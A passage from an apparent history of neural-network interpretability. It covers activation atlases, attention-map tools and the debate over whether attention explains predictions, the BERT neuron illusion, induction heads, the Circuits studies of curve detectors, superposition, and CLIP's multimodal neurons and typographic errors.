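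The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The pathologists' agreement on atlas cells was 0.58 for nine types of tissue, 0.82 for a small set of broad cancer groups, and 0.11 for eleven specific cancer types. Labels based on attribution agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another, at least where the classes were easy to tell apart.

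Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from pathology itself rather than the images, because experts also disagree more about real tissue when the categories are finer. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the confusion must come from the images, since agreement on the same nine tissue types was 0.75 for real scans and only 0.31 for synthetic images of each class. The team treats the images as exploratory summaries, not as causal explanations of the network's decisions. Agreement among pathologists shows that experts can interpret the images, which no one had shown for the original atlas, but it doesn't show that the network uses what the experts recognize.

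Other researchers have kept the map and dropped the synthetic images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP to lay out features found inside language models that detect suicidal ideation in text. The paper uses the map mainly for exploration, not to define which features belong together, and such a layout can support little more than that.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) presents "prediction-conditioned atlases", which contain synthesized images but no grid of averaged activations. For 16 correctly classified bird photos per model, the researchers ranked channels by their estimated contribution to the prediction, selected groups of 1, 4, 8 and 16, and synthesized images of what they encode. Separately, they intervened on the same channels inside the network and measured the effect on its decision, using randomly chosen channels and channels of similar activation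 for comparison. The selected groups affected the decision. The paper uses the images to illustrate what the channels contain, and only the interventions as evidence that the network relies on them.

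## 2016 to 2022: explorers for language models

Feature visualization is hard to apply to text. It works on images by making small changes to pixels, but a small step from "cat" toward "dog" doesn't produce a word. Most explorers for language models therefore showed what happened inside a network as it processed real sentences, which gave them the same strengths and weaknesses as dataset examples.

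### Maps of words and phrases

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, called an embedding. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) presented a web application from Google that displays embeddings as points in two or three dimensions. Users can rotate the display, isolate a cluster and lay it out again, or click on a point to list its nearest neighbors with their distances. The list is more reliable than the layout, because methods like t-SNE distort distances, as they do in activation atlases.

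Google's engineers also wanted to find meaningful directions, so the tool lets users build an axis from two searches. It averages the points that match each search and uses the difference between the two averages as the axis. In a collection of email phrases, the team reported a "surprisingly regular relationship" between phrases ending in periods and those ending in exclamation points, but gave no measure of how regular it was.

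*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) visualizes recurrent networks, the usual design for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a vector called its hidden state. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the entries of the hidden state that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then retrieves the 50 passages in the dataset with the most similar set of entries. When the team marked "a very marked improvement", all the matches were other noun phrases.

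Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" this kind of hypothesis. To check it, they worked outside the tool, computing the same on-off pattern for every labeled multi-word phrase in a test collection and plotting the results. Noun phrases and verb phrases separated in the plot, although the network was trained only to predict the next word. They also found that single entries rarely had a readable meaning in text, apart from a few that tracked quotes, brackets and commas.

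### How to read an attention map

From 2018 the most studied language models were transformers, such as Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which predicts the next word. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token i, a head computes a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and then

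weight_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σₗ exp(q_i·k_l),

output_i = Σⱼ weight_ij v_j.

If a token's query has dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers say the token "attends" mostly to the first. An attention map draws these weights as lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights. It leaves out the value vectors, so a thick line can lead to a token that contributes almost nothing to the output.

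The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention maps for every input. BertViz, which Vig (2019) described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, has three views of these maps. One draws the attention of chosen heads as lines between tokens, another shows every head as a thumbnail, and the third breaks a weight down into the entries of the query and key vectors that produced it.

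Vig used BertViz to look for gender bias in GPT-2. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the model continued "She" as if the pronoun referred to the nurse and "He" as if it referred to the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig proposed this head as a possible source of the bias. Testing this would require changing the head and seeing whether the continuations changed. BertViz couldn't edit the model, and Vig listed that as future work.

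The Language Interpretability Tool (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) let users edit text and rerun the model on it, and also showed attention maps, embedding plots, accuracy tables and heatmaps of important words. In one case, a BERT model correctly classified the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and a heatmap marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, as a reader would expect.

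The tool could also measure gender bias over a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues loaded the tool with sentences in which a pronoun referred either to a worker or to someone else, then selected those about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model correctly resolved 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female pronouns. This shows that the model's errors follow the stereotype but, unlike Vig's example, doesn't identify a responsible component.

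### Heads that track grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues used attention maps to test how well each of the smaller BERT's 144 heads identified grammatical relations in labeled newspaper sentences. For each word, they took the word it attended to most as the head's prediction of the word it depends on. They compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

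| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Always guessing the next word does as well as the head that scored 70.4% on nouns that modify other nouns. For direct objects, the best head beats the baseline by 47 points, which is much too large a gap to explain by the choice of the best of 144 heads. Clark's team also reported that no single head did well at grammar as a whole.

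These results show that certain heads' attention lines up with grammatical relations, but not that BERT needs those heads to process grammar. Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a text, but gradients indicated that changing this attention would barely affect BERT's output. They suspected that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. If so, some of the thickest lines on an attention map are among the least important.

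### Whether attention explains a prediction

Many papers used attention weights to explain a model's decisions, typically by highlighting the words in a review that received the most weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks with a single attention layer before the final decision. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

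Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. In a network without the recurrent part, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent part lowered the agreement because it mixes information from other words into the vector at each position. A large weight at "waste" may therefore reflect words elsewhere in the review.

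For the second test, they replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A search found very different weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, a score of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. One exception was a network that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

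Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and cut out the part of the network that computes the weights. They hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same single-number output.

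Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They fixed all the attention weights to be equal and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On one news dataset the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so results on that dataset couldn't settle the question. On the diabetes dataset it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention, and succeeded on all four remaining datasets. So alternative explanations exist, although the weights couldn't differ as freely as in the earlier search. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original weights evidently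 contained information about which words mattered. The imitators' weights worked much less well than the originals on three of the four datasets, and equally well on the anemia dataset.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention can give a plausible account of a decision, and the weights aren't arbitrary, but a heatmap alone can't establish that the network relied on the highlighted words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone trying to establish this should use attention when other methods are designed to estimate the importance of input words. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people and concluded that attention didn't work as an explanation that increases human trust and reliance, even on tasks where it agreed well with other importance measures. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large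 Language Models*, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

### A neuron with three meanings

Dataset examples for text had a different problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT's final layer. Six of the seven researchers had helped build the Embedding Projector or the Language Interpretability Tool. The team ran sentences through BERT, took the vector at the marker that opens every text, and listed the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron.

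The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed by dataset, even though the model was the same. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a clear label, which would probably have been wrong.

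The team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets to find out how common this was. Two annotators looked at each list of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top-activating sentences or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
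| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns they reported. But random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, which wasn't quite true in image networks. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. For most sentences, a simple classifier could identify the source dataset from BERT's vectors, so the strongest activations in different datasets come from different regions of the vector space.

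The second cause explains why each list has a pattern. BERT places similar sentences close together, so if one question about song lyrics lies far out in some direction, others probably lie beside it. The list then shows a cluster that happens to be at the edge of the dataset, rather than a concept that grows stronger along the direction. To test this, the team compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors in the full space. The overlap was greater for neurons with a pattern (0.026) than for neurons without one (0.010), but both numbers are small, so the support is modest. A few unusual sentences also recurred often. On Quora, the most distant 1% accounted for 48% of all top activations. The illusion persisted when the team removed these unusual sentences.

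Annotators were the third cause. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some directions in BERT do have a consistent relationship with particular words, but a list of top sentences is a poor way to find them. The team divided sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none. The team annotated only the final layer and informally checked layers 2 and 7.

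### Induction heads

A claim about attention heads has held up much better. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that their group at Anthropic had earlier found in transformers with two layers. It continues repeated text. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the token after it. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
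2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat".
3. The head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit for "sat".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It can also cause errors. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, training that produced induction heads made a model better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

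Attention displays played a limited part in the discovery. BertViz could show one component of the mechanism, and *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) used it to show a GPT-2 head that attends mainly to the previous token. A map of that head does not show that a later head uses its output. Olsson and colleagues credit the discovery to a mathematical framework for decomposing small transformers, which let them read the mechanism from the weights. They later used interactive attention maps to examine heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied repeated text also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German.

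Induction heads are defined by a test that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an attention map. Researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure whether the head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and whether it raises that token's logit. Random tokens have no topic or style, so the test avoids the problem that misled people about neuron 221.

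Olsson's team proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the drop in prediction error between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the drop grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model assigns about 1.5 times as much probability to the correct token. Induction heads formed during the same period of training, while one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the abrupt increase in in-context learning.

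Something else might have caused both changes, so the team altered the architecture to let each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to do the matching. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had the usual MLP layers, the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism was only suggestive. The team had no such experiments for large models and described its evidence there as correlational.

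### Later tests of induction heads

Other researchers have confirmed the narrower claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the models' accuracy at predicting synthetic sequences fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse at this task but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training weakened in-context learning, while encouraging it had the opposite effect. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads harmed a model's ability to recall a list in order more than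 removing random heads did.

Later work has narrowed the broader claim. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined, but removing the MLP in the same layer damaged in-context learning at least as much as removing the top head. In the smallest model, the effect was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concluded that a largely separate set of heads drives in-context learning. These "function vector" heads carry a compact representation of the task shared by the examples in a prompt. Part of this disagreement may come from how in-context learning is measured, since learning a task from a few examples is different from predicting the 500th token better than the 50th. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model learning a graph's structure from its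 prompt wasn't well described as purely an induction machine.

Theoretical work has meanwhile described the mechanism more precisely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proved that the two-layer circuit can combine exact matches with looser ones, much as older statistical language models did. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents the two-step circuit as the explanation for small models and says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones but keeps the same core principle.

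### Why some claims held

The claims that held up can be tested on text other than the examples that suggested them. Anyone can score a model's heads on random tokens, or count how often a BERT head picks out a verb's direct object. The label "song meanings" for neuron 221 had no such test, and it failed when someone tried another dataset. Some claims had good tests but were still too broad. Induction heads are still accepted as a mechanism, but they haven't been established as the explanation for most in-context learning in large models. Attention weights can still suggest which words matter, though they can't be taken as the reason for a model's decision.

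It is still easier to find a pattern with an explorer than to establish one. *MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a browser for models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the last layer of one model, 6 of the 8 experts used most for biomedical prompts were not among those used most for legal prompts. Raman and colleagues used five prompts per subject and called the pattern "not yet a statistically established finding". A next step would be to compare two batches of legal prompts, since their top experts may differ too.

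## 2020 to 2021: the Circuits articles test claims about single neurons

In March 2020, researchers at OpenAI returned to InceptionV1 to see how much they could learn about its individual neurons. They published the work as a series called Circuits in *Distill*, an online journal of interactive machine learning articles. *Distill* described the plan as going through the network neuron by neuron, since it was small enough for a group to cover.

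### Three claims and an objection

The opening essay, *Zoom In*, makes three claims that its authors called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activations.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these circuits too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

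Olah and colleagues noted that interpretability researchers had no agreed way to judge such work. Some wanted a benchmark and others wanted user studies, both of which mainly assess whether a method is useful. The essay proposed treating interpretability as a natural science and asking whether statements about a network are true. It is hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about a whole network, but many circuits have fewer than a dozen features, and the behavior of the smallest can be predicted mathematically. Claims about circuits are narrow, however. A correct account of how InceptionV1 detects a curve explains little about why it labels a photo "beagle". The team hoped that people could eventually combine such accounts to explain the network's labels.

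Morcos and Leavitt published their criticism seven months later and listed *Zoom In* among the works that based claims solely on visualization or other qualitative evidence. They argued that a striking picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not the picture is accurate. People who judge pictures by eye can also pick the ones that suit them, often without realizing it.

One of their examples, which they credit to the researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random noise. Suppose its activation is higher the more probable an image is as a sample of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value varies independently around gray. The most probable image is plain gray, so feature visualization may produce a gray square. But samples of noise look like static. If each of d pixel values has a standard deviation of 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from plain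 gray, which is about 388 for the 150,528 values in an input to InceptionV1. The gray square would maximize the activation but would mislead people about what the neuron responds to in practice.

Morcos and Leavitt also doubted that neurons with clear meanings matter much. Earlier experiments had measured class selectivity, or how much a unit's response varies between classes. Networks with more selective units didn't generalize better to new images, and sometimes generalized worse. Some of this evidence came from removing units one at a time. This is an imperfect test because other units may duplicate the missing one, and because the network was trained with that unit in place. Morcos and Leavitt therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Reducing selectivity did little harm to performance, and some networks performed better with less. Results for language models were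 mixed. In one study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" hardly affected the model's ability to label sentiment.

These experiments are better evidence against the importance of a "beagle neuron" than of a curve detector. Clocks, cups and butterflies all contain curves, so even a perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity. The two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. Morcos and Leavitt wanted more research on patterns spread across many neurons, and *Zoom In* already defines features as directions in its first claim, though the Circuits team mostly studied single neurons.

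Morcos and Leavitt wanted to keep intuition as a source of hypotheses, provided that the hypotheses could fail. They took one idea through four versions:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons | They could exist without being important |
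| Average | If accuracy depends on such neurons, removing them should reduce it | It predicts the effect of an intervention |
| Strong | Removing curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions, removing those should do more damage | It predicts where the damage will occur and compares two explanations |

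On this scale, "InceptionV1 contains curve detectors" is only a weak hypothesis. That is a little unfair to the Circuits articles, because a detailed account of what a neuron responds to can be wrong in many ways. But the scale does show that such an account leaves open how much the network needs the neuron. Lee and colleagues returned to this standard in 2026 and found that causal and mechanistic research met it better than other interpretability work, but they rated its hypotheses only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

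### Ten neurons that detect curves

The Circuits team chose curve detectors for its most thorough study. Almost everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors, while many researchers doubted that they have detectors for ears or faces, and curves fall in between. Artificial curves are also easy to draw. The study focused on ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own range of orientations. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, did much of the work.

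Calling these neurons curve detectors involves four claims: curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that often appears alongside them; the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colors and textures; they have no important second function; and together they cover every orientation.

The team began with feature visualization, which produced curves for all the neurons, even when the team added the diversity term.

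A synthetic image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron could have a second function at lower activations. The team therefore looked at photos from the whole activation range of one neuron, 3b:379, including the negative values that the layer would normally replace with zero. The highest activations came from arcs that resembled the synthetic image. Weaker ones came from arcs that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative came from arcs more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This is stronger evidence for the label "curve" than a list of top examples, which is all that researchers had for BERT's neuron 221, because it also tests the label against weak and negative responses.

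But many of the top photos contained clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To check, the team used attribution to the previous layer, which needs little guesswork because each earlier unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. The team synthesized an image from the contributions for each photo, and these images contained curves.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. His labels matched the activations well, but many images that activated the neuron didn't seem to contain a curve. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of these, and the team suggested that the neuron was "superhuman" at finding them. That may be true, but attribution wasn't an independent check, because many of the inputs to 3b:379 come from earlier curve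 detectors. An image synthesized from those inputs will tend to contain curves even if the photo contains only an accidental pattern.

The neuron activated in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Strong activations were too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation level occurred. Most of the images that Cammarata would have called curves also seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Labeling errors may partly explain this. Suppose that, out of a million image patches, 1,000 strongly activate the neuron and all contain curves, while 890,000 don't activate it at all. If a person mislabels 1% of the second group as curves, that adds 8,900 false curves, far more than the 1,000 real ones in the first group. The team therefore decided not to report precision and recall, the usual measures of a detector's accuracy.

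It instead weighted each activation by its size. A neuron's average activation is

E[a] = Σ a·p(a),

where p(a) is how often activation a occurs, so each level contributes a·p(a). An activation of 10 that occurs 10% of the time contributes 1, and so does an activation of 500 that occurs 0.2% of the time. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labeling errors and noise in the neuron's response. That is plausible, but a figure of 55% leaves the claim that the neuron has no second function less secure than the others. Olah and colleagues allowed for this by concluding only that any other stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect.

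To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team rotated photos that activated one of them and plotted the responses of all ten. Each neuron's tuning curve was a smooth bump around a preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. Two large gaps and some smaller ones remained between the curves. Other neurons that respond to two orientations partly filled these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors in the gaps by breaking the activations down into a larger set of features.

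The most convincing tests used drawings, because a drawn curve contains only what the researcher puts in. The team varied the orientation and curvature of simple arcs. Some arcs activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photos, even though the drawings looked nothing like photos. Color and lighting made little difference. The team also drew angles to check whether the neurons would respond to any shape with edges in the right places. Angles produced some response, which grew as the team rounded the corner.

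The same drawings showed that the neurons are fragile, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move an activation by several standard deviations. The tuning curves accurately describe general trends but don't reliably predict the response to a particular drawing. The team found similar fragility as early as the network's second layer.

The team had expected to understand the family of curve-detecting neurons in a week, but spent months on it. It said it had understood the basics at first glance, and the longer study mostly confirmed that impression. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label thousands of neurons quickly, but curves are about the easiest shape to judge correctly from a quick look.

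### Reading the circuit and rebuilding it

All these tests use only the neuron's inputs and output. The Circuits team also wanted to learn from the weights how the neuron works.

A curve detector in layer 3b gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in layer 3a. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each pair of units, with one weight for each relative position. When a 3a curve detector and a 3b curve detector have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. Small curves therefore excite the 3b detector at every point along its preferred arc where they line up with the arc. 3a curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, so they reduce the response. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the 3b detector, so understanding one of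 these detectors is enough to understand most of the others.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this account to build curve detectors by hand. The algorithm has four stages:

1. Filters in the earliest layers respond to short edges at particular angles.
2. Rough line detectors combine edges that lie along a line.
3. Better line detectors and early curve detectors combine the rough lines.
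4. Full curve detectors combine lines and early curves along an arc.

Olah chose the weights himself instead of training them or copying them from InceptionV1, and Cammarata extended the result. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its rotational symmetry reduced what they had to work out by a factor of about 50. They then tested the handmade neurons and the originals on drawn curves, and both sets responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

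This is a demanding test because a vague explanation can't be turned into working weights. If the team had misread a stage, the handmade neurons would probably have responded to the wrong shapes. But the result shows only that the algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves. The handmade version was less robust to variations in color and texture, so the trained neurons must do something that the four stages don't include. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights whose role the team didn't understand.

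### Fifteen neurons that nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine detail beside a smooth or blurry area. These units are harder to dismiss than curve detectors as a case of the team finding what it was looking for. Researchers could have guessed that a vision network would have curve detectors, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals.

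Photos often have high-frequency detail next to a low-frequency area where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The top photos for one neuron included the mesh of a microphone and the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But it also responded to the boundary between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so the neurons don't simply detect where objects end. The article then tested the neurons on generated patterns with a different frequency on each side, varying the orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

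The weights showed that all fifteen neurons took their strongest inputs from the same two groups of units in the previous layer. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, both mostly regardless of orientation. The team isolated the groups with non-negative matrix factorization, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had used to group neurons. Here the team factored the weights instead of the activations, and allowed negative values for positions so that a group could excite a neuron on one side and inhibit it on the other.

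A simplified detector for fine detail on the left and blur on the right would compute

a = max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left),

where H and L are the responses of the high- and low-frequency groups on each side. With fine detail on the left and blur on the right, H_left and L_right might both be 1 and the other two 0, so the activation is 2. An image with fine detail everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the two sides gives −2, which becomes 0. Rotating the arrangement produces the rest of the family. The team checked the two groups separately with patterns of a single frequency, and each responded to the frequencies it was supposed to detect. The account did have exceptions. One contributing unit, for example, already had a spatial structure of its own, but seemed to act as an ordinary high-frequency detector.

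In the next layer, these neurons mainly help to detect boundaries. Of the 20 units in layer 3b with the strongest connections to them, eight are boundary detectors of some kind. Unit 3b:345 responds to vertical boundaries and receives positive weights both from neurons that detect fine detail on the left and from those that detect it on the right. This makes sense, since an object can be on either side of the boundary.

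The team also found similar neurons in other networks, at similar depths:

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Depth is the layer's position divided by the total number of layers. Each network had its own family, whose members together covered all orientations. The team also factored the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a further network, InceptionV3, and found the same arrangement of a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group.

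That partly meets the standard Olah and colleagues had set themselves for establishing universality, which requires showing that the same feature forms in many networks and then that the same weights build it. The weights matter because fur detectors and dog-body detectors might be active in the same photos but would have different inputs. The evidence is still limited to a few convolutional networks, and people knew what they wanted to find when they looked for the neurons. Most of the networks had also learned from the same photos. For a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places, the article reports only some candidate detectors, for three orientations.

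### Neurons with several meanings

The main obstacle the team reported was polysemantic neurons, such as unit 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. The synthetic images for this unit included whole cat heads with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the team concluded that it responds to separate things and not just to a look shared by cats' eyes and car headlights.

Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for reading circuits from weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections. A large positive weight might matter for cars but be incidental for cats, and a researcher can't tell the difference from the weight alone.

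The team got an idea of where these neurons come from by studying a car circuit. Layer 4c has a dedicated car detector, but the next layer has no neuron that detects only cars. The car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Zoom In* calls this superposition and suggests that it lets the network use fewer neurons, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

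Suppose four neurons each detect a different dog feature, and a car activates all of them at 0.5. A later unit can detect cars by halving the sum of the four activations. A car gives 1, while a single dog feature at full strength gives 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. But two dog features together also give 1, and the unit wrongly detects a car. Sharing neurons this way works only if the features that share them rarely occur together.

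The team hoped to "unfold" such neurons into separate features, or to train networks that don't form them, but had no method for either. Superposition also complicated the team's reply to Morcos and Leavitt. If the network stores features across many neurons, a catalog with one page per neuron is organized by the wrong unit, even if someone tests each page carefully.

### CLIP and the written word

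The final layers of CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI announced in January 2021, contained the most striking neurons and some of the most troubling. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions from images and text on the internet. Because it can compare an image with any text, people can use it as a classifier by writing a list of labels, without training it on those categories.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in the image-processing part of CLIP that respond to a subject across photos, drawings and writing. Neuron 244 responds to photos of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider". The paper compares it to a human neuron, described in 2005, that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. A face detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, hardly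 responds to drawings or text.

The team checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, and the team couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. The researchers made these judgments themselves, using synthetic images, top photos and top words. As the lists for BERT had shown, the strongest examples can contain convincing patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

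For a few neurons, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports labels for images from the whole range of activations, as Cammarata had done for curves. Of about 650 images labeled for a "Donald Trump" neuron, over 90% of those that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photos of his associates, such as Mike Pence, had a weaker effect. The results were less clear for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Someone looking only at the top examples would have labeled the neuron "African countries" and missed this more common and more socially sensitive behavior.

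CLIP responds to both objects and words, so writing can substitute for an object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested trying to fool it with text. Chelsea Voss then tested the idea. When the team wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten text in real photos often fooled the model too. OpenAI traced a similar mistake to neuron 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog made the model label it a piggy bank.

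Like the baseball that turned a whale into a shark, this is a prediction about behavior that the output could have contradicted, but it is much easier to exploit because an attacker needs only a pen and paper. Neuron pages don't deserve all the credit for the discovery, which began with Radford's observation that CLIP could read. The mistake also doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the meerkat, since it had to choose one label for an image that contained both the animal and the word "iPod". Other people soon found that more carefully worded labels made the errors less common.

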